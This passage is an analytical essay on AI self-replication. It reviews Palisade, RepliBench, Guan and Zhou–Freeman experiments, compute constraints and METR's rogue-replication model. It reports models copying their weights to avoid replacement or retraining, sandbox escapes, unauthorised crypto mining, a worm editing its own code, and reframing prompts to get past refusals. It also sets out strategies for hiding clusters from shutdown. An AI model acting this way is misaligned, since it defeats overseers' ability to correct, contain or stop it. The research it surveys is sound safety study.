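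The working group had cut the copies of Conficker off from their makers but had not removed them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million computers still infected six years after the outbreak began. The typical country's total fell by 37 per cent a year, and at that rate a million infections would take about thirty years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the study found no effect on the rate. Internet providers may have thought the worm no longer worth removing, since a copy without instructions did little. Cutting a program off from its makers is a much weaker defence if the program can keep working without them.

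So premise 4 is true of ordinary software, and premise 3 is nearly true of its copies. The damage was still limited. Code Red and its successors cost an estimated $2.6 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and in each case most of the affected organisations recovered within weeks. Kurzweil was right that such programs had not destroyed the networks they spread through, but the response to these outbreaks mostly came after the worm had finished spreading.

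### How quickly cyberweapons lose their value

The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A matter of time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to do harm is so temporary. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when he wrote, and nobody doubted that they worked. An exploit stops working on any computer whose owner repairs the flaw it relies on, and using the exploit can reveal that flaw. Smeets thinks this favours great powers, which can presumably best afford to keep finding replacements.

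An attack also uses up surprise, which attackers can't regain by finding a new flaw. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, made the failures look like ordinary faults, and Iran dismissed some of the staff. In Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets points out that Iranian engineers would now suspect a cyberattack at once.

A cyberweapon can work more than once, though some writers say otherwise. Hall and Rowe argue in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the victim must first notice the attack and work out which flaw it used, and then someone must write and install a patch. EternalBlue strongly supports their argument. By the end of May 2017 it was probably the most famous exploit in the world, and the patch was more than two months old, but NotPetya's makers still used the exploit in June.

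How fast an exploit loses value therefore depends on the target. A state that wants to get into one well-run military network may lose its chance within days of the exploit's discovery. A worm's maker can infect any computer that remains unpatched, and enough did for Conficker to keep growing for two years after the patch came out. Patching makes a leaked exploit dangerous for less time than a stolen warhead, but it does little to protect hospitals and small businesses that update late.

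The decline in value also depends on the exploit staying the same. Every worm in the table carried attacks its makers had chosen beforehand, so defenders who analysed one copy knew what to repair on every computer. Guan and colleagues argue that this limit would not apply to a worm that used an AI model to devise a new attack for each computer it targeted.

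## Tests of AI systems that copy themselves

A worm that devises its own attacks, like the one Guan and colleagues describe, must break into a new computer and then set up a working copy of itself there. The earliest tests of AI systems covered only the copying. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai connected two open-weight models to software that could run commands and told each one to replicate itself. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in nine. In March 2025, the same group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves, including one with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer.

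Sceptics pointed out that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. But a virus follows fixed steps, while the Fudan agents planned their own and changed the plan when something went wrong, such as when software was missing. This made their copying more adaptable. However, the agents already had access to the place where the copy was to go, and an agent that can copy itself only where its operator has given it access can't spread.

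In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into separate tasks. An agent has to obtain resources such as computing power, copy a model's weights from where they are stored, install them on new machines, and keep its access to those machines. The institute tested seven leading models. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

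To pass, a model had to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which it would have if it succeeded on 7 per cent of them. At that rate, a system that had to complete four tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 40,000 tries. A system that notices its failures and tries again would do far better. Scores on separate tasks therefore don't show how often a model could do the whole job, and the institute cautioned that even a model that passed every task might fail at it.

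### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested hacking and self-replication together in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 runs. Most used two isolated environments on one server, which stood in for two computers. One environment held the agent and a model's files, and the other ran a web application with a single planted flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to take control of the other machine and install a full copy there, including the weights, the harness and the software for running the model, and then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

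The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model doing the work | Model installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% |
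| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% |

Excluding refusals raises the success rates. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent. The samples are also small. A result of 16 in 48 is consistent with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent, which is too wide a range to conclude that Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are equally good at this task.

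Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. The difference in working copies is too large to be chance, and it comes mostly from the newer model's greater ability to move a very large file to an unfamiliar machine and get software running there. System administrators do this kind of work every day, and developers want their models to be good at it. A developer could train a model to refuse to attack computers, but a coding agent that couldn't install software would be hard to sell.

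Palisade also tested whether the copies could make copies. It saved the state of a machine after an agent had successfully copied itself there, then used that machine to start an attack on another with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at this second step and 6 per cent at a third, excluding refusals. At those rates, if each copy got one attempt, a chain would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries.

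Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself in a chain to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy started the next and gave it the original prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was still able to continue. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a single demonstration can't show how often one would succeed.

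The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and none of the protections that a company would normally use. Their applications also stored login details for the machines they ran on, which real applications rarely do. The agent's prompt included the target's location, and every target had suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most large models run on.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

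Guan and colleagues tested a worm that had to find its own targets. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and small devices, and left it alone for seven days. The agent started with no knowledge of the network's layout or flaws. On average, it identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The copies made further copies, reaching five generations on average and seven in two of the runs.

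Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The worm reached a larger share of the network than this because several copies could try the same machine in turn, each with a fresh approach. Guan and colleagues also set up three machines with flaws that had become public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training. When they supplied the published advisories, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This result supports the claim that an AI worm would not be limited to attacks chosen in advance. Patches would still block the attacks they covered, but owners would have less time to install them.

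The figure of 20.4 refers to the spread of the harness, not the model. The team had only 30 GPUs for all its runs, so every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target, the agent installed both the model and the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. Even in the intended design, only the 5 machines meant to have GPUs would run the model, and copies of the worm on the other 28 would depend on them.

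The researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for packaging and launching itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it wrote the commands itself. With the tools, it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled. The researchers also planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and installed no antivirus or other active defence. But they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

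The number of infected machines rose at first in a roughly straight line, then levelled off as only the machines that were hard to infect remained. The experiment gives no evidence that an AI worm would grow exponentially in a larger network, but it is a poor test of the question because its 33 machines left room for only five doublings.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, though nobody had told it to improve itself. Later copies could inherit these edits. Because of the edits, Guan and colleagues could not trust the worm's logs, so they counted copies by checking the machines directly.

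### Small models on cheap devices

A replicator that needs a GPU can run on relatively few machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could instead use cheap devices such as television boxes and internet-connected ovens. Both work at Anthropic, which published the results on 12 October.

The first experiment tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware in the test. Someone writing an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type of device in advance, so this ability may be the most useful thing a model could add to a worm.

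The researchers also split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply takes 43 minutes, and the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. The researchers had bought and networked the boxes, so this tested whether the model could run on such hardware and involved no copying by the model.

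The test of spreading used eight cloud machines, each running a simulated Android device, behind a firewall. The agent started on one and had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

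The devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent did not need to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the simulated devices and ran on a separate server throughout. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

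Small models did better at setting up a model on a device when earlier copies had left them notes on how to do it. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, though each generation did not necessarily improve on the last. A population of identical models could learn in this way as it spread, without any training, but it could also pass on bad advice.

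Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 at these tasks by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call the date a rough estimate. Matching GLM-5.2 would only mean spreading through eight devices that require no login. They say small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. They expect these replicators to take days to double, far longer than Slammer took, but think they would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point.

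Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable the smallest models can be. He gave a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights a list of three household devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal test, and the model was a ninth the size of the one that set itself up on eight kinds of hardware. But such mistakes matter much more for a replicator, which must get a long series of steps right.

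### When a copy is a copy of itself

Only some of the systems in the 2026 tests were replicators, whose copies can copy themselves too.

| Test | What directed the copying | What reached the new machine | What the new copy needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, open-weight models | A Qwen model | The same model, its harness and its prompt | A suitable target |
| Palisade, closed models | Claude or GPT | A Qwen model and its harness | A prompt, and Qwen's own ability |
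| Guan and colleagues, main runs | An open-weight model on shared GPUs | The worm's harness | A connection to the GPUs |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | The worm and a smaller model | A connection to GLM-5.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself, so its 81 per cent success rate applies only to the first generation. The installed Qwen models make any further copies, at Qwen's much lower success rate. The 81 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that Claude can copy itself, but it is useful for Palisade's purpose in testing closed models, which was to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

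It would still make little difference to the machine's owner that the program running there was Qwen. A closed model that can't reach its own weights could launch an open-weight model that anyone can download, and the second model could continue on its own. In some runs, the agents downloaded Qwen from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine, and Opus 4.6 did this most often. Keeping the weights of the most capable models secret doesn't prevent this kind of spread.

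In the eight-device test, the harness replicated while the model directing it, GLM-5.2, stayed on its original server. Hintze's point about viruses, which borrow their metabolism from a host, suggests that the harness can still count as a replicator even though it depends on the model. But this dependence makes the system far easier to stop. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have ended the replication, much as cutting off the central server would stop a device built on Merkle's broadcast architecture, because the smaller models the harness left behind could not have completed the cycle themselves.

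An agent could copy even less of itself. The agent that users recognise is often a prompt and some files of notes that give the model a name, a manner and a set of aims. These files are tiny compared with the weights. If the agent copied them to another account on the same service, or to any computer that already has the same open-weight model, a very similar persona would start up there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* would not count this as a complete copy.

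Text can also spread through AI systems that have no goal of copying anything. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a message caused AI email assistants to include its instructions in the emails they sent, passing them to other assistants. In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described chatbot users who posted texts online that could bring out their chatbot's persona in other people's chatbots. These users did the copying themselves, sometimes because the persona had encouraged it.

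Copying a persona mainly spreads a set of aims. It does not spread a dangerous capability in the way that copying weights does, because the new host already has the model. But notes may contain skills too, as the jump from 45 to 84 per cent suggests. The developer of a closed model can block the accounts that use the persona, but no one can do this if the model is open-weight.

### Ability and inclination

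In all three 2026 studies, researchers told the agents to spread. The results therefore measure ability and provide almost no evidence about whether a system would try to copy itself without being told to. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each new copy continued because its predecessor had sent it the same prompt. Without the prompt, a copy would have waited for a request.

Other experiments have tested whether models are inclined to copy themselves, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews several of them. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under pressures that might arise in ordinary work. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand on such a cluster, so some of these attempts may have been clumsy attempts to manage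 demand.

In two studies from 2024, models tried to copy themselves without being told to. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers planned to replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights off its developer's servers in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The Fudan group also reported that systems sometimes copied themselves without an explicit instruction.

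These attempts depended on situations the researchers had arranged. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although its measure of the ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. If models automatically became inclined to copy themselves as they became able to, some attempts should have appeared over that period. Palisade accepts that current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves, but expects this to change as developers train models to pursue longer tasks. A system that has to finish a month's work does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training might reward it for seeking both. This is plausible, but what training rewards would depend on what developers count as success. If they penalise a model for taking resources it was not given, training could instead discourage this behaviour.

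How much a system's own inclination to copy itself matters depends on who launches it. A criminal can tell a system to spread in one sentence, as Palisade did in its test. Premise 4 requires only that AI systems can spread without people, and a worm that a person starts, as Morris started his, still spreads without people afterwards. Inclination becomes important if a developer's own system escapes, since nobody would have told it to spread.

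Models also refuse such instructions, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs at the first step of Palisade's chain, in none at the second and in 78 per cent at the third. Presenting the task as a security exercise could get around a refusal. A copy that refuses makes no further copies, so even inconsistent refusals would slow an outbreak, unless whoever started it had first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing.

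### Models that left their test environments

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a preview version of its model Claude Mythos had escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing it. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the model hacked its way to internet access and then sent a message. Futurism treats the announcement partly as hype, since Anthropic also cited the model's dangers as its reason for not releasing it publicly. The incident is still evidence about real flaws, which the tests with planted flaws can't provide.

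The Mythos incident is not evidence of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that it involved no transfer of weights. When a closed model "escapes" this way, its commands reach computers they should not, but the model still runs on its developer's hardware. Anthropic could therefore have ended the episode by switching the model off. That would not have been enough if the model had copied its weights to outside computers or set up an open-weight model there.

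Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This case is more relevant to what AI systems are inclined to do than the replication experiments are, because nobody had asked the agent to mine. But the agent was using computing power for mining, and the article does not report that it copied itself.

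Researchers use the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* for the abilities a system would need to gain resources, copy itself, avoid shutdown and adjust to new conditions without human help. The incidents and experiments cover different parts of that list, and they can't simply be added together because they involve different systems. The Mythos preview had far greater hacking ability than the small Qwen model that copied itself across three continents, but its weights were much harder to take. A system would need both the necessary abilities and accessible weights, and the models that can most easily copy themselves are at present among the weaker ones.

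### Soft targets and visible traffic

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed Anthropic's experiment as "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the devices required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

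Kurtzer is right that the eight-device test involved no hacking, and Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged this by calling it an upper bound. His objections are weaker against the earlier studies by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, in which the agents did have to break in. In most of Palisade's runs, the researchers' software launched each new attacker. When the agent had to do this itself, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B. The agents also launched each new attacker themselves in the chain across four machines. The success rates were low, but the successful runs answer the objection that only the researchers kept the process going.

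The targets in all three studies were poorly defended. Palisade replies that AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers anyway, and that its study adds evidence about the copying that follows a break-in. That is a fair defence, but the study doesn't show how an AI replicator would fare on the internet, where most machines have no flaw it could use and few have a suitable GPU. Palisade thinks that finding machines with both would probably be the main obstacle.

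Some experts Live Science consulted stressed the size of the models and the traffic that copying them would create. They worried more about people misusing AI than about systems spreading on their own. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes. The new copy then starts an unfamiliar program and keeps an expensive processor busy, which the processor's owner may well notice. Palisade answers that AI companies move large models every day, so the traffic may not stand out. Its agents also transferred the models in several ways and set up their copies differently, which would make it harder to write a single rule for detecting them. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

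A rough calculation shows what this disagreement turns on. Suppose that a copy survives for ten days and makes one attempt an hour, or 240 in all. Suppose also that it succeeds a third of the time against a suitable machine, as Qwen3.6-27B did, and that a share *v* of the machines it tries are suitable. Its reproduction number is then

R = 240 × v × 1/3 = 80v.

The population grows if more than one in 80 of the machines it tries is suitable. If owners notice the traffic and remove each copy within a day, each copy gets only 24 attempts, and more than one in eight machines has to be suitable. Ordinary scanning software could rule out many unsuitable machines beforehand, which would raise *v*. The experiments provide an estimate of the success rate but not of *v*, because Palisade chose a suitable target for every run and Guan and colleagues put a flaw on every machine.

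Premise 4 is therefore true if it means that an AI system can pass from one poorly defended machine to another without help. These studies do not establish whether one could keep R above 1 on the real internet. That probably depends on how small a capable model can be. The models that can complete the whole cycle are large enough to be conspicuous and need hardware that most machines lack. A model that fitted on a television box could spread to far more machines and would be much less likely to attract attention, since hardly anyone monitors such devices. This is why Zhou and Freeman's forecast matters, even though the test behind it was easy. If small models do reach GLM-5.2's level, the objection about visible traffic will be much weaker, and the one about soft targets will depend on how many cheap devices their owners have left open.

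## What a copy needs in order to run

How far an AI system can spread depends on how many machines could run it. Premise 5 is that no scarce input limits the number of running copies. A running copy must be loaded into a machine's memory, but it can then act as dozens of agents at once, because a processor can extend many texts each time it goes through the weights. "A million copies" could therefore mean a million idle files, a million busy servers, or 20,000 servers running fifty agents each.

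### Memory, speed and rent

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit into memory. The space they need is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits each, and users can round them to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes. At 20 megabits a second, sending the smaller file takes 1.5 hours and sending the larger one takes about 56 hours.

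The hardware for a single copy is affordable to rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* runs Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines, on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of the newer H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model such as Kimi K2 would take up about 500 gigabytes, so it would fit on eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same rate per chip, those would rent for $20 to $32 an hour.

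| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Time to send at 20 megabits a second | Rented chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | One A100 | $1–2 | $8,800–17,500 |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 6.8 hours | Two H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 56 hours | Eight H100s | $20–32 | $175,000–280,000 |

The chips in the first two rows have room for more precise weights than 4 bits.

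A computer with too little memory for a model can sometimes still run it, but slowly. For each token of a reply, the computer has to read all the weights the model uses, so the most tokens per second it can produce for one text is its read speed divided by the size of those weights. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which allows roughly 250 tokens a second from the 13.5-gigabyte model. Ordinary desktop memory, at about 100 gigabytes a second, allows about seven. A computer that has to read the weights from a fast disk at 5 gigabytes a second needs 45 minutes for a 1,000-token reply, about as long as Anthropic's television boxes took. A copy that slow could not hold a conversation with a fraud victim, but it could still search for unpatched devices.

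If a million people downloaded the trillion-weight model, they could store the files without much trouble, but loading every copy at once would take eight million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Copies of this one model would use about half of that stock, so premise 5 fails at that scale.

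### Chips as the fissile material of AI

Chips are compared to plutonium because they are scarce at this scale. Only a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A government that wants to restrict chips can start with those companies and the countries they work in, much as nuclear suppliers restrict parts for enrichment plants.

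In October 2022, the United States barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed a slightly weaker chip for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover that chip too. The controls had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money.

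Large data centres are also hard to hide, much like enrichment plants. A training cluster of 100,000 H100s, with its servers and cooling, draws something like 150 megawatts, which requires a grid connection that the power company knows about and buildings that satellites can photograph.

The comparison is much weaker for running a model than for training one. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so an inspector who found every large data centre in a country would still miss it. The American rules of 2022 governed shipping chips, so a Chinese company could still use chips in another country over the internet.

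Smugglers also get chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were H100s, they could hold 17,500 loaded copies of the trillion-weight model. A nuclear control regime that lost enough plutonium for 17,500 bombs in a year would have failed completely. Losing that many chips is tolerable if the aim is to keep a rival's industry smaller than one's own, because that depends on the rival's total supply of chips.

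American policy suggests that export controls are meant to slow competitors rather than cut them off. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nuclear states do not sell plutonium to rivals on such terms. Export controls can slow a competitor that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but they offer little protection against someone who wants only eight.

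### Smaller models and cheaper work

Plutonium also differs from computing in that physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and weapons designers later managed with less, but they can't go below that minimum. Nobody knows the minimum number of weights an AI model needs for a given ability, and so far developers have kept reducing the number they use.

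Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, for example, tracks the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. At 4 bits per weight, PaLM would need 270 gigabytes of memory, which takes four H100s, and Phi-3-mini would need 1.9 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

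The exam probably flatters small models. It asks for short answers, and a developer can train a model on similar questions. A replicator needs to get through a long series of steps, which defeated the smaller models in Zhou and Freeman's test. Still, the trend matters for premise 5, because it changes the ceiling on the population. If the people and systems that hold a model can use *C* chips, and each loaded copy needs *m*, then the number of loaded copies can't exceed

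K = C/m.

Export controls and security affect *C*, while better training methods reduce *m* and can't be stopped at customs. If *C* doubles in a year while *m* halves, the ceiling rises fourfold. Fitting a trillion-weight model's ability into 27 billion weights takes log₂(1,000/27), or about 5.2, halvings. This would take about five years if the required size halves annually, or about a year and a half at the pace of the exam example.

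The price of using a model has also fallen. According to the same Stanford report, performance that cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 cost 7 cents in October 2024. The cost of a whole task has not fallen as fast, because people now give models longer tasks, which use more tokens. When the research nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Much of that would be text the model reads, which takes less time than writing. But writing even half a million tokens would take Anthropic's television boxes 15 days. So cheap devices may be able to hold a capable model well before they can run it fast enough for long tasks.

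### Renting, stealing and reusing chips

A warhead ties up its plutonium for as long as the warhead exists, and an explosion destroys it. Chips can be used to plan a break-in in the morning and for other work in the afternoon. Anyone with a credit card can rent eight H100s for a few hours, and the owner may never learn what the renter ran. This weakens the idea of accounting for chips as inspectors account for nuclear material. An inspector who finds all the plutonium where it should be knows that nobody has made a bomb from it, but can't tell how chips have been used by confirming that they are all in place.

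Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they wear out or become uneconomic within several years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If a country lost all access to new chips, its computing power would decline within a decade, but an embargo on plutonium would not shrink its existing plutonium stockpile.

Renting is the simplest route for an AI system as well as for a person, since models did well at dealing with companies that rent out machines in the AI Security Institute's tests. Some of these companies do little to check their customers. In a 2024 online debate about replication, one participant mentioned having rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. That is a single anecdote from before most of the experiments on self-replication, but even where companies check identity, the checks do little to stop someone with a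 convincing false identity.

Stolen computing is free, but the most useful chips are also the best guarded. A replicator therefore has to choose between powerful machines whose owners will probably notice the theft and weak ones whose owners won't. An H100 that a thief uses for a day costs its owner $60 to $96 in lost rent, which is good reason to investigate. A neglected television box earns its owner nothing and may run other people's software for years.

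Gaming computers fall between these extremes. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-weight model, and a great many of these cards are in private homes. Criminals have secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for years, which shows that theft of computing power can last even though it makes the machine hot, noisy and slow.

A thief could also combine the memory of cards in different homes. Twenty-five such cards have 600 gigabytes between them, enough for the trillion-weight model. Each card would hold a few layers and pass its results to the next. For a model built like Kimi K2, those results come to about 14 kilobytes per token, so a home connection of 20 megabits a second could carry more than 170 tokens a second. The delay is a bigger problem. If each transfer takes a twentieth of a second, a token needs at least 1.25 seconds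 to pass through all 25 homes, and a 1,000-token reply takes 21 minutes. The chain also breaks whenever someone switches off one of the computers. A stolen network like this could run a large model, but slowly and unreliably.

### METR's model of rogue replication

In November 2024 METR published a model of "rogue replication", its term for AI systems supporting themselves and evading shutdown without human help. The model's four stages begin after a capable system is already outside anyone's control, for instance because someone released or stole its weights.

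1. *Income.* The agents earn money, legally or not. METR's main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to pay money into the wrong account. It estimated that 5 per cent of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
2. *Access to chips.* A company that sells or rents chips may want to know who the customer is. METR thought agents could get past basic checks by using shell companies, or could buy gaming cards from shops. It put gaming cards at about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference.
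3. *Growth.* The agents spend their income on more chips, which run more agents, which earn more income.
4. *Resistance to shutdown.* The agents spread themselves over many small, hidden clusters, so that the police can't stop them all by raiding one. After speaking to experts, METR concluded that agents who competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of the clusters.

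METR found no decisive barrier at any stage, but its researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would get beyond 10,000 H100 equivalents. At the 2026 rents above, 10,000 H100s cost between $219 million and $350 million a year, so the income in the first stage would be about enough if it lasted. But banks and companies would respond to fraud on this scale, and their response might work unusually well against thousands of copies with the same flaws. Earning the money would also make it harder for the agents to stay hidden, because they would need to deal with many people to earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and each dealing is a chance for someone to trace them.

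Ten thousand H100s could run tens of thousands of agents, enough for a huge criminal organisation. With one eight-chip server per site, they would occupy 1,250 sites, each drawing about as much power as a car charger. Yet they would make up less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if rogue agents never held more than 1 per cent of those chips, they could still have as many as 150,000.

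METR gave the threat lower priority, even though it had found no decisive barrier, and focused more on whether AI systems could speed up AI research. That order makes sense because a leading developer has far more chips than the rogue population in METR's model, and its systems can already use them without having to earn money, hide or fool a supplier. A model reliable enough to run a hidden criminal business for months could probably also do serious damage inside the company that made it, and could do it sooner.

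METR still considered rogue replication in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as one of only two routes to serious danger alongside automated AI research, but judged it very unlikely over the following six months. It based this judgement on how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 40 minutes, and even a pessimistic projection gave OpenAI's models less than 13 and a half hours by April 2026. METR thought some tasks would still be too long for the models, including setting up inference that keeps working when hardware fails, which a replicator on rented or stolen machines has to do. METR also noted that agents did worse in real settings than on tests. Some that could solve hard programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

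Those six months ended in the spring of 2026. Leading models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the argument from task length is no longer very reassuring. The argument about real settings has held up better, because a replicator also has to deal with people who are trying to catch it.

### A threat or a test of ability

In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, in Paris, and Épiphanie Gédéon argued that people were badly neglecting autonomous replication and adaptation. They reasoned that if a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI system can steadily earn that much by using it, the system can support itself, and anything more will pay for further copies. They expected the number of copies to level off at some point, but this did not reassure them, because the model would only have to survive in one place to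 spread again. People could download it again and relaunch it, or a copy could lie dormant on a private computer.

They also expected natural selection of the kind Hendrycks describes to push the population towards taking control over time, even if no early copy had that aim. They put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 per cent for systems that could adapt fully, including by altering their own weights to avoid identification. They wanted a non-proliferation treaty before such systems existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates their case and adds that the usual safety measures, such as monitoring requests to a model or switching off its servers, would stop working once a system could replicate reliably.

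Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that replication had begun as a benchmark and that people had lost sight of this. Many people can buy computing power and install a model, and researchers can test whether an AI system can do so too. Failure is reassuring because a system that can't do these tasks probably can't do anything much more dangerous by itself. Passing takes much less skill than the expert hacking that a serious attack would require. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks similarly tracked replication as an ability that called for safeguards.

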